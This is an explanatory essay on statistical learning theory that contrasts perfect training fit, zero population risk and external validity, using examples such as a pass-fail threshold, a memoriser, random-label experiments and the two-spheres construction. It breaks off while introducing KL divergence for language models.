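# Perfect on the training data, perfect on the whole population: what each shows about a learned predictor

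## What do training fit, population risk and external validity mean?

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that maps an input to a predicted output, such as a chest scan to a diagnosis or a student's homework marks to a forecast of the exam result. A computer usually builds the function from examples, and people then judge it by how often it is right. A predictor can be right on every example used to build it. It can also be right across an idealised population of possible inputs, too large to list, from which those examples were a small sample. Neither guarantees good results on the cases where somebody will actually use the predictor, which may come from a different population. Distinguishing these kinds of success takes some statistics and two terms that psychologists coined for experiments on people.

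### A threshold learned from ten students

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, introduces the subject with the example of predicting whether a student will pass the final exam from the student's average homework grade. The simplest predictor is a threshold that forecasts a pass for grades above it and a fail for grades below it. To keep the calculations easy, suppose that grades are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that students pass exactly when their grade is at least 0.5. The learning program has no access to this cutoff. It gets the records of ten students from last year, five who failed (grades 0.04, 0.13, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.41) and five who passed (0.58, 0.66, 0.79, 0.87 and 0.95).

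Those ten records are the training set. Each is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the grade and $y_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The predictor $h_t$ outputs 1 when $x \ge t$ and 0 otherwise. For every threshold $t$ above 0.41 and no higher than 0.58, $h_t$ predicts all ten results correctly. The records give no reason to prefer one of these thresholds over another.

Scoring a predictor requires a loss, a number $\ell(y', y)$ for how bad it is to predict $y'$ when the truth is $y$. The usual choice for yes-or-no predictions is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Other uses need other losses. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 Danish kroner and a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000. A right answer has zero loss in both cases, so a predictor that is perfect under one loss is perfect under the other,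 but changing the loss can change which of two imperfect predictors scores better.

The training error is the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat R_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

With ten students and the zero-one loss, the training error is the share of the ten that $h$ gets wrong. A training error of zero is a perfect fit, which statisticians also call interpolation.

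The ten students stand for a larger population, and "population" has two senses. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, explain them with an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A machine makes bolts, which go into boxes of 100. Its owner can ask how many bolts in a given box are defective. That question is about a finite set of objects, and checking the whole box would answer it. The owner can also ask how many defective bolts the machine produces on average, which is a question about a random process that could go on making bolts for ever. In this second sense, which learning theory mostly uses, the population is a probability distribution, a rule that assigns a probability to every region of possible outcomes.

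In the exam example, the distribution $P$ gives every interval of grades a probability equal to its length. The support of a distribution is the region of inputs where it places probability, here the interval from 0 to 1. If no student ever scored below 0.3, the support would start at 0.3, and no sample from that population, however large, would include a student below that grade. Most of the theory also assumes i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sampling, which means that each example is drawn separately from the same distribution. Seldin points out two ways this assumption can fail. The training examples may depend on one another, as when ten students all copied the same homework, and then their average loss may approach the population's slowly or never. Or the new cases may come from a different distribution, and then the average loss on the old examples is an estimate for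 the wrong population.

The population risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big] = \int \ell(h(x),y)\,dP(x,y).$$

The integral extends the sum over ten students to all possible students, weighting each range of grades by its probability. The predictor $h_t$ errs only on grades between $t$ and 0.5, so its risk is the length of that gap, $|t - 0.5|$.

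A perfect fit is compatible with almost any risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, construct a predictor that returns the stored answer for any input in the training set and 0 for everything else. (Their inputs are papayas, which may or may not be tasty.) Here it is beside three others, all applied to the ten students:

| Predictor | Training error | Population risk |
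|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5, the true rule | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour: copy the result of the training student with the closest grade | 0 | 0.005 |
| Threshold at 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Lookup table: stored answers, otherwise "fail" | 0 | 0.5 |

The nearest-neighbour predictor switches from fail to pass at 0.495, halfway between 0.41 and 0.58. Its training error had to be zero whatever the results were, because each training student's nearest neighbour in the training data is that same student (as long as no two students have the same grade but different results). Large neural networks are similarly flexible and can fit even random labels.

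In practice nobody can compute the population risk, because nobody knows $P$. The standard remedy is to split the data, build the predictor on one part and score it on the other, the held-out test set. Hardt (2025) calls this "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The test error uses the same formula as the training error, but on different students. The learning program chose its predictor to fit the training students, so the average loss on them tends to be lower than the population risk. The test students had no influence on that choice. Once the predictor is fixed, they are interchangeable with any future students from the same distribution, so the test error equals the population risk on average, though it can be higher or lower on a single test set.

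### Inputs too many to list

A set is countable if its members can be put in a list, possibly endless, in which each member has a finite position. Otherwise it is uncountable. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable. He published a simpler argument in 1891. In its usual modern form, we can take any list of numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals, and build a new number whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. We use no 0s or 9s in the new number because some numbers have two decimal forms (0.4999… equals 0.5). The new number is between 0 and 1 but differs from every number on the list, so no list can include them all.

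The probability that a student's grade is exactly 0.7 is zero. It is at most 0.02, the probability of the interval from 0.69 to 0.71, and at most 0.002, the probability of the interval from 0.699 to 0.701. Narrower intervals push the bound below any positive number. Any countable list of points also has probability zero. We can cover the first point with an interval of length $\varepsilon/2$, the second with one of length $\varepsilon/4$, and so on, so the total length is at most $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as we like. A set that can be covered this way has measure zero. The whole interval still has probability one, which is consistent because probabilities add up only over countable lists, and no countable list contains every point in the interval.

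This is why the lookup table does so badly. It predicts a pass at only five grades, which together have measure zero, so getting them right leaves its risk at exactly one half.

A single input can have positive probability even when there are uncountably many possible inputs. If a fifth of all students hand in flawless homework, the grade 1.0 has probability 0.2. Such a point is called an atom, and a lookup table that stores the correct output for it predicts correctly for that fifth of the population.

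The population risk is the score on a test of every possible grade from 0 to 1, with each stretch of grades counting in proportion to its probability. A perfect score means $R(h) = 0$. We can call this test the uncountable test set, though that is a descriptive phrase rather than an established term. Similarly, *Estimating Risk and Test Error*, a set of lecture slides from UBC Statistics, uses "test data" to mean hypothetical, infinite data that nobody ever sees. *Generalization*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, likens the population risk to the error on an infinite stream of new examples. Even an infinite stream reaches only countably many inputs, which have total probability zero under a continuous distribution. The average loss along the stream still converges to the population risk with probability one, because the draws are random and do not depend on the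 predictor, but the stream never covers every input.

### Internal and external validity

Training error, test error and population risk all refer to a single distribution $P$. A teacher who learns a threshold from last year's class wants to use it on next year's, perhaps with a different exam. The terms for that step come from outside machine learning. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced them in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley (1963) applied them to research on teaching in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and Campbell and Stanley considered it the minimum needed to interpret any experiment. External validity concerns "to what populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" the effect generalises.

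Suppose pupils with a new textbook score higher at the end of term than at the start. They have also grown older and had practice with the test, so the book may have done nothing, and the conclusion that it raised their scores lacks internal validity. Now suppose the book did help, but only because the test at the start had alerted the pupils to the topic. The finding is true of these pupils but may be false of pupils who never took the first test, so its external validity is limited. Campbell and Stanley thought that the question of external validity, like the question of induction, can never be completely answered, and they warned that features of a study which strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other.

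Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, report that Campbell later gave as one motive for the distinction that the emphasis on randomised experiments in the 1950s had left students with the impression that randomisation dealt with every threat to validity. A random split into training and test data can lead to much the same mistake, because it protects the estimate of risk on $P$ but not on any other distribution. Shadish and colleagues also insist that validity is a property of inferences, never of designs or methods. Their opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues from the researchers about when to start and stop, so the inference that it could do arithmetic was wrong even though its taps were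 correct.

Machine-learning researchers use the terms internal and external validity more loosely than in their original sense, which concerns cause and effect. For a predictor, internal validity is whether a result holds for the population and setting studied. Repeatedly tuning predictors against the same test set is a typical way to lose it. External validity is whether the result carries over to other populations, settings or tasks. The target population is the set of cases on which people will use the predictor, or about which they make a claim. Any difference between it and the population behind the training or test data is a distribution shift. Even an exact value of $R(h)$ concerns only internal validity.

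### Five claims about one predictor

Someone who says a predictor "works" may be making any of five claims. Each claim after the first needs evidence beyond what supports the previous one.

1. The predictor fits its sample. Its training error is zero, which is true of the lookup table as much as of the true rule.
2. It passes a finite test. This takes held-out examples that played no part in building it.
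3. It is right on almost all of the population, meaning that its mistakes, if any, have total probability zero. The threshold at 0.45 fails this standard, yet it has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of getting twenty new students right.
4. It is right on another population. Suppose a second course awards extra credit, so that grades run up to 1.2, and students again pass from 0.5. A predictor that forecasts a pass only between 0.5 and 1 has zero risk in the original course and misjudges every student above 1 in the new one.
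5. It follows the intended rule. Stretch that predictor's range of passes to 1.2 and it is right in both courses, but it is still not the rule "pass from 0.5 upwards".

The difference between a finite test and a population affects how people should read AI test scores. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark, a standard test, from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the population are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are a sample from it. Two language models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population.

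In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules into nested sets that resemble the list of claims. Some rules solve the training data, some of those also solve an i.i.d. test, and among those is the intended solution. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and location, because it had learned the locations. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the original test, since the moons were smaller. People expect the rule to be based on shape, but Geirhos and colleagues grant that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the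 beholder", so somebody has to state the intention before anyone can test the fifth claim.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, measured how much two predictors with equal test scores can differ in accuracy on longer problems. They trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by writing out every step in one long text. A second version had the same architecture but was given only the current subproblem. On held-out expressions whose solutions stayed within the training length, both versions got at least 99.6% of final answers right, with identical scores in every length band. On solutions more than five times the training length, the version given only the subproblem scored 76.4%, while the version given the whole text scored 9.7%, roughly what guessing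 a digit would give.

Yang and colleagues also give an example that needs no network. The domain is every string of up to four 0s and 1s, and the task is to decide whether a string consists of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A predictor that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else is right on the entire domain, but it is wrong on 000111 and every longer string of the same form.

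## What does a perfect fit on the training data show?

A perfect fit shows that a predictor gives the right output for every input on a finite list. Its accuracy on the whole population depends on the probability that an input drawn from the population is on the list, and on what the predictor does with every other input. Both are easy to work out for a program that only memorises.

### The memoriser

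The memoriser is the lookup table from the ten-student example, except that it flips a fair coin for any input it has not stored. Suppose that every input has one correct label, either 0 or 1, and that we draw 500 training inputs from $N$ equally likely ones, with replacement, so the same input can turn up more than once. A particular input escapes one draw with probability $1-1/N$ and all 500 draws with probability $(1-1/N)^{500}$. On average, then, the draws cover a share

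$$C = 1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{500}$$

of the population. The memoriser is right on all of that share and on half of the rest, so its average accuracy is $C+(1-C)/2$. Here are the results for five populations, in all of which its training error is zero:

| Population | Share the 500 draws cover | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely inputs | 39.4% | 69.7% |
| 1,000,000 equally likely inputs | 0.05% | 50.02% |
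| Grades spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The same, but a fifth of students get exactly 1.0 | 20% | 60% |
| An endless list with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 99.7% | 99.9% |

In the third population the stored points have measure zero, so even 500 million of them would add nothing to the score.

The memoriser's accuracy on the whole population depends on the total probability of the inputs it has stored. The number of possible inputs, which is finite in the first row and uncountable in the third, can't fully explain the drop from 69.7% to 50%, as the last two rows show. The fourth population also has uncountably many inputs, but 500 draws are practically certain to include its atom at 1.0. The fifth has infinitely many inputs, yet the memoriser does far better there than with a million, because a handful of atoms hold nearly all the probability. Only a distribution without atoms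 guarantees that the stored inputs have a total probability of zero for every finite sample.

### Error off the training set

The figure of 69.7% averages a perfect record on stored inputs with coin flipping everywhere else. Someone who wants to know whether the program has learned anything may prefer to leave the stored inputs out. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, write the two measures side by side, with $X_D$ for the set of inputs that occur in the training sample $D$:

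$$E_{\text{iid}}(h)=\Pr[Y\neq h(X)], \qquad E_{\text{ots}}(h,D)=\Pr[Y\neq h(X)\mid X\notin X_D].$$

The first is the ordinary i.i.d. error, which is the population risk under the zero-one loss, and the second is the off-training-set error. For the memoriser, the off-training-set error is 50% in every row of the table, while the i.i.d. error ranges from 0.1% to 50%. Roos and colleagues prove that the two errors can differ by at most $\Pr[X\in X_D]$, the probability that a new input is one of the stored ones, so they are equal when that probability is zero.

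David Wolpert used off-training-set error to ask what a good fit proves if we assume nothing about the world. The training data contains the labels of about 394 of the population's 1,000 inputs. The other 606 could have any of $2^{606}$ combinations of labels, all consistent with the training data. For each unseen input, half of those combinations agree with the predictor's output. So if we weight all the combinations equally, every predictor, including the memoriser, has an average off-training-set error of one half. Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) shows more generally that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods there are as many possible targets on which the first has the lower expected off-training-set error as targets on which the second does. This holds even if one method selects the candidate that does best on held-out data and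 the other selects the one that does worst. Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992) concluded that anyone who fits a function to a training set and then uses it is relying on an assumption about the physical universe.

Roos and colleagues accept the theorems but dispute the pessimism some people drew from them. Learning theory has many guarantees about i.i.d. error, and these carry over to unseen inputs when the training inputs have little total probability. The training set provides evidence of whether they do, because if a few inputs had much of the probability, some of them would probably have appeared twice. In a data set of 4,177 abalone (a shellfish) with no repeated input, the i.i.d. error and the error on unseen inputs differ by at most 0.04, with 95% confidence. For a set of 20,000 images of letters with 1,332 repetitions, the corresponding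 limit is 0.65, which is too large to be useful. Roos and colleagues also warn against assuming that measurements on a continuous scale never repeat. Rounding gives individual values positive probability, and a census data set with continuous components had 25 repetitions among its 32,562 records.

### When a perfect fit is evidence

Guarantees about i.i.d. error need a restriction on the predictors that the learning program could have returned. The simplest case is a finite class $\mathcal H$ of predictors that somebody fixes before looking at the data. Call a predictor bad if its risk is above $\varepsilon$. It gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $n$ independent examples right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $|\mathcal H|$ bad predictors, so the probability that any of them fits the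 whole sample is at most $|\mathcal H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in $\mathcal H$ that fits all $n$ examples has

$$R(h)\le\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Suppose $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$. If the class has $2^{100}$ members (about $10^{30}$), the numerator is $69.3+4.6$ and the risk is at most about 0.7%. If it has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ members, the bound is about 69, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 when the class has about $2^{14{,}420}$ members.

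On 10,000 distinct inputs, the memoriser can reproduce any of $2^{10{,}000}$ patterns of labels, so a class that includes all its possible outputs has at least that many members. The bound on its error is therefore at least 69%, which is too weak to show that the memoriser predicts better than a coin flip.

The bound is consistent with Wolpert's result, in which a fit proves nothing. If all labellings of 10,000 distinct inputs are equally likely, the chance that at least one of $2^{100}$ fixed predictors fits them is at most $2^{100}/2^{10{,}000}$. A predictor from such a small class therefore almost never fits, and when one does, it fits by luck and is useless on new inputs. The bound allows for this because $\delta$ limits how often, over all possible samples, a bad predictor fits by luck. It isn't the probability that a predictor is bad once we have seen it fit. To get the second probability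 from the first, we need some reason to think that a member of the class could be right, and that again depends on what we assume about the universe, as in Wolpert's result.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an update of their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the class of predictors that a neural network can reach is small enough for a bound of this kind. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and airplanes, and replaced every training label with one chosen at random. Then they trained several standard networks on it with the same settings they used for the true labels.

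The networks reached zero training error on the random labels. Their test error was 90%, the same as guessing among ten categories. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels without any change to its settings. The networks could even fit images of random noise.

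In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. Training error was zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew. So even when the architecture and settings are the same, someone who knows only that the training error is zero cannot tell whether a network predicts well on new images or no better than chance.

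The results were also hard to explain with existing theory. A class that can match almost any labelling of the sample is far too large for the finite-class bound to be useful, and the same is true of more refined bounds that measure how well a class can fit noise. Regularisation, which means using any device that favours less complex predictors, such as a penalty on large weights, does not seem to resolve this difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the regularisers, the networks trained on true labels still did very well on new images. With the regularisers on, the ImageNet network still learned about 90% of the random labels.

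### Memorising without harm

A predictor can memorise its examples and still make sensible predictions on other inputs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives an example that differs from our memoriser in only one respect. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values, plus sixteen binary features unrelated to the label. The true label depends on whether the informative feature is in the upper or lower half of its range, and then noise flips 15% of the labels overall. Even the best possible predictor therefore has an error of 15%. Nikolaou calls any error above this the excess risk.

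The learning program stores all 4,096 training examples in a lookup table, wrong labels included. For an input that is not in the table it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same informative feature. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so the table covers less than 1% of them, and the vote decides nearly every new case. Nikolaou compared this program with four standard methods on the same task:

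| Method | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with majority vote | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting (adds up many small trees) | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Single decision tree | 0.001 | 0.131 |

The training error is probably not exactly zero because a few inputs occur twice with conflicting labels, and no function can match both. All five methods memorise the noise in the sample to the same extent, but they differ in whether that noise affects their predictions on other inputs. The nearest-neighbour method copies one stored label, right or wrong, to each new input, whereas a single wrong label has little effect on a majority vote.

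Overfitting is usually called benign when the predictor fits noisy labels perfectly and its excess risk still shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It is tempered when the excess risk settles at a positive level, as it does for the nearest-neighbour method. It is catastrophic when even the prediction that the method makes most often across different samples is wrong on part of the population.

Nikolaou also proposes ranking perfectly fitting methods without labels, by training two copies of each method on separate halves of the data and counting how often their predictions differ on new inputs. On 15 real data sets with label noise, choosing the method whose copies differed least left 60% less avoidable error than choosing with a held-out test set. This way of ranking fails when both copies give the same wrong answer.

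Benign overfitting can happen only if new inputs hardly ever coincide with training inputs, as Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. The same fact made our memoriser useless. Where a predictor has stored a noisy label, it is wrong more often than it needs to be, and these errors add up if those inputs keep recurring. Under a distribution without atoms, they recur with probability zero, so the predictor's answers on the training inputs, right or wrong, don't affect its error on the whole population.

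How often this happens in real networks is less clear. The firmest results concern linear regression with more adjustable weights than examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), researchers have proved that benign overfitting occurs for this solution under explicit conditions on the data. For neural networks, *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work assumes inputs with far more dimensions than there are data points. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting that assumption, with 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images.

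### Why training finds a good fit

A network can fit its training data in countless ways, most of which might be useless on new inputs, yet training often ends at a useful one. A common explanation is implicit bias, a tendency of training to reach some perfect fits rather than others, though nobody deliberately built it in. Zhang and colleagues give the example of linear models, where stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, always ends at a solution with small weights.

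The training method may matter less than this suggests. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which researchers drew a network's weights at random until they found a setting that fitted the training data. These networks could generalise about as well as normally trained ones. Wilson's explanation is that, in a large network, settings that fit the data and generalise take up much more of the space of possible weights than settings that fit the data but don't generalise.

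*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for a hypothetical learning program that picks uniformly at random from all settings of the weights, within some range, that fit the training data. Suppose the network has width $W$ and depth $D$, and a much smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, could explain the data. The small network can be embedded in the large one in a great many ways, with the spare weights free to vary, so a random choice is likely to land on one of these or on something that behaves similarly. The error is at most of order $wdWD/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, and a small network of width 10 and depth 3 is enough, then $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

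The theorem also covers a small fraction of wrong labels. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupt, the guarantee becomes roughly $W\epsilon$, so at a width $W$ of 1,000, one wrong label per thousand makes it vacuous. Nobody could run this program on a real network either. But the theorem shows that a perfect fit can generalise without any help from the training method, provided a small explanation exists.

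Wilson argues more broadly that none of this requires a new theory. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, but with a penalty that grows with the power of each term, it will fit a straight line to data that lie on one. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but is biased toward simple solutions where they fit. The bound is close to the finite-class one, except that we give each predictor a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replace $\ln|\mathcal H|$ by $\ln(1/P(h))$. If simple predictors get large weights, they have good guarantees however large the class is. With weights based on the length of a compressed file, a predictor that takes 100 bits to describe and fits 10,000 examples perfectly has a risk of at most about 0.7%, even if it comes from a class of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ predictors.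 Wilson's version of the bound also allows for training errors, which makes it weaker for a perfect fit, at about 6%.

This version gives the right result for random labels. A network that has memorised random labels in ten categories has to contain about 3.3 bits of information per label, so it can't be compressed well, and the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee. For true labels the bound can be informative. Wilson cites a guarantee that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability. That limit is well above the error of good networks, but well below the 90% error of random guessing.

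Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that explanations of this kind leave a gap. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of predictors, and a theorem connects it to generalisation. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the individual predictor, which depends on the language used to describe it, so a predictor with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another. Compression bounds do apply to individual predictors, but they are tight only if the predictors that fit the data have short descriptions in an encoding chosen beforehand. The bounds don't explain why this should be so for photographs of dogs and airplanes. That explanation has to come from the photographs, or from how people collect and label them.

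Both sides seem right, because they are answering different questions. If someone fixes the encoding in advance, a bound of 16.6% is a valid guarantee for that network, whatever the reason for it. But the bound doesn't explain why real data allow such short descriptions. Wilson's answer is that neural networks and real-world data share a bias towards simplicity, which is an empirical claim about the world, of the kind that Wolpert said every fitted function needs.

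### Two spheres

The memoriser is perfect on a set of measure zero and useless elsewhere. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found networks that are wrong on a negligible set of points but accurate on the rest of the population. They were testing uniform convergence, the technique behind most bounds on generalisation, which limits the gap between training error and risk for every predictor in a class at once. After the random-label experiments, many researchers hoped to rescue the technique by shrinking the class to the predictors that training produces.

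They first examined existing bounds of this kind, which depend on the size of a network's weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their networks' test error fell as the number of training examples $n$ grew, roughly as $n^{-0.43}$. But the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weights grew with the training set.

Then they built cases in which no bound of this type could work. In one, the inputs are points spread evenly over two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. (Gilmer and colleagues had used the same design in 2018 to study other errors.) Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, until it classified 99% of the points correctly by a wide margin. Its error on new points was low and fell as the training set grew.

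Next they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of them. The decision boundary should run between the two spheres, but near each training point it bulged far enough to include the neighbouring patch of the other sphere. New points almost never land in these bulges, because two random points on a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 1.4 apart, while the moved copy of a training point is only 0.1 from the original.

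A linear example makes the mechanism exact. Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a signal part equal to $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of squared length $1/n$, and a noise part of $D$ random coordinates, each with variance $32/D$. One step of training from zero sets the signal weights to $2nu$ and the noise weights to the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. The prediction is correct if the output times $y$ is positive. We can work out this number for three kinds of input:

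- For a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the example's own noise, which is part of the weights, contributes about 32. The total is 36.
- For a new example, the signal contributes 4. The noise is unrelated to the weights and contributes about 0, give or take 1 if $D$ is 1,024 times $n$. The prediction is wrong about 3 times in 100,000.
- For a training example with its noise reversed, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about $-32$. The total is $-28$, so the prediction is wrong.

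The reversed training set is just as probable a sample as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of all possible samples, but it has to exclude the same ones for every predictor. Each predictor has its own bad sample, so the bound cannot exclude them all. For some predictor, the bound must therefore be at least as large as the difference between a risk near 0 and an error of 1 on its bad sample. This holds even if the class contains only predictors that training produces and that have a tiny test error. The same reasoning applies to the spheres.

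In these settings, two-sided uniform convergence can't explain why the predictors generalise, however the class is narrowed. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general have the same structure, simple on a large scale and intricate close to the training points, but they don't prove it. They also don't rule out that this technique works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, or that a different technique explains the rest. Their results are compatible with useful bounds for compressed networks, and Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression may work by removing the intricate part.

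Bartlett and Long raise the sharper limitation that the sphere example shows a good predictor doing badly on an unlucky sample, while someone certifying a predictor that fits its training data worries that a bad predictor might do well on the sample. A one-sided bound would be enough to address that worry. Nagarajan and Kolter had set hypothetical one-sided bounds aside, but they showed that the PAC-Bayes bounds people usually present as one-sided also fail in their settings.

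Bartlett and Long then prove a negative result that addresses the certifier's worry, for minimum-norm linear regression on noisy data. They compare two populations. One has a finite list of inputs only a constant factor longer than the training set, so new cases often repeat training inputs and the memorised noise keeps causing errors. The other is continuous, so inputs never repeat, and the excess risk shrinks towards zero. After repeated inputs are merged and their labels averaged, the training sets from the two populations are statistically the same, and so are the resulting predictors. This limits any bound that depends only on the predictor, the sample size and the confidence level, and that does not get much worse very quickly as data are added. If such a bound is valid for the first population, it must be far too pessimistic for some continuous populations, because the predictor is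 the same whether or not its training inputs came from a finite list.

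## What would a perfect score on the whole population leave open?

Suppose a predictor got a perfect score on the uncountable test set, and the labels contain no noise, so a single true function $f$ gives the correct output for each input. We would then know the predictor's output on almost every input in the population, but we wouldn't know its output on inputs outside it, or how it computes any of its outputs.

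### Right almost everywhere

Under the zero-one loss, zero risk means that the predictor $h$ differs from the true function $f$ only on inputs whose total probability is zero. Mathematicians say that $h$ equals $f$ almost everywhere.

When the output is a number, such as a forecast exam mark, the usual loss is the squared error, and the proof needs one more step. For each positive whole number $k$, let $A_k$ be the set of inputs on which $h$ differs from $f$ by more than $1/k$. Each of these inputs has a loss above $1/k^2$, so the risk is at least $P(A_k)/k^2$. If the risk is zero, then $P(A_k)=0$ for every $k$. Any input on which $h$ and $f$ differ belongs to some $A_k$, and a countable union of sets with probability zero has probability zero, so $h$ and $f$ differ with probability zero.

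A predictor can be right almost everywhere and still make many mistakes. Suppose a predictor follows the true pass-fail rule from the ten-student example, except that it gives the wrong answer whenever the grade is a fraction, such as 3/4 or 0.58. Its risk is zero because the fractions are countable, yet it makes infinitely many errors in every interval of grades, however short.

Such errors can't happen if $h$ and $f$ are both continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output. Two continuous functions that agree almost everywhere agree on the entire support, which is the set of points $x$ such that every interval around $x$ has positive probability. (With several input variables, balls replace intervals.) To see why, suppose $h$ and $f$ differ by $d>0$ at some point $x_0$ in the support. By continuity, they differ by more than $d/2$ throughout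 some interval around $x_0$. That interval has a positive probability $q$, so the squared-error risk is at least $qd^2/4 > 0$. Zero risk therefore rules out any such point.

The proof doesn't work for classifiers, because their outputs jump. A continuous function on an interval that takes only the values 0 and 1 has to be constant, so no useful pass-fail rule is continuous. "Pass from 0.5 upwards" and "pass above 0.5" both have zero risk, but they differ at a grade of exactly 0.5. Many classifiers first compute a continuous score and then compare it with a cutoff, but the zero-one loss doesn't determine the score either. With a cutoff at zero, the scores $x-0.5$ and $(x-0.5)^3$ give the same decision for every grade. If we know in advance that the predictor is a threshold, the threshold must be at 0.5 and we can work out nearly everything about the predictor, but only because we restricted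 the class of predictors.

A perfect score on the population doesn't determine a predictor's values outside the support, even if the predictor is continuous. In the course with extra credit, a continuous forecast of the exam mark that is perfect for grades up to 1 must approach the right value as the grade comes down towards 1, but at a grade of 1.001 it could be anything. An assumption about the class of functions the predictor belongs to can fill this gap too. For example, two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. But many neural networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so they compute functions made of straight pieces, which can bend sharply at 1 without changing at any grade below it.

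### Language models with minimal loss

A property of a predictor is identifiable if an unlimited amount of the available kind of evidence would be enough to determine it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that many properties people value in language models are not identifiable from the test loss, even when that loss is as low as possible.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one extra nat of loss means that the model gave the right token a probability about 2.7 times smaller. Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect model has some loss, so the counterpart of zero risk is the minimum possible loss. A model's excess over this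 minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)\big].$$

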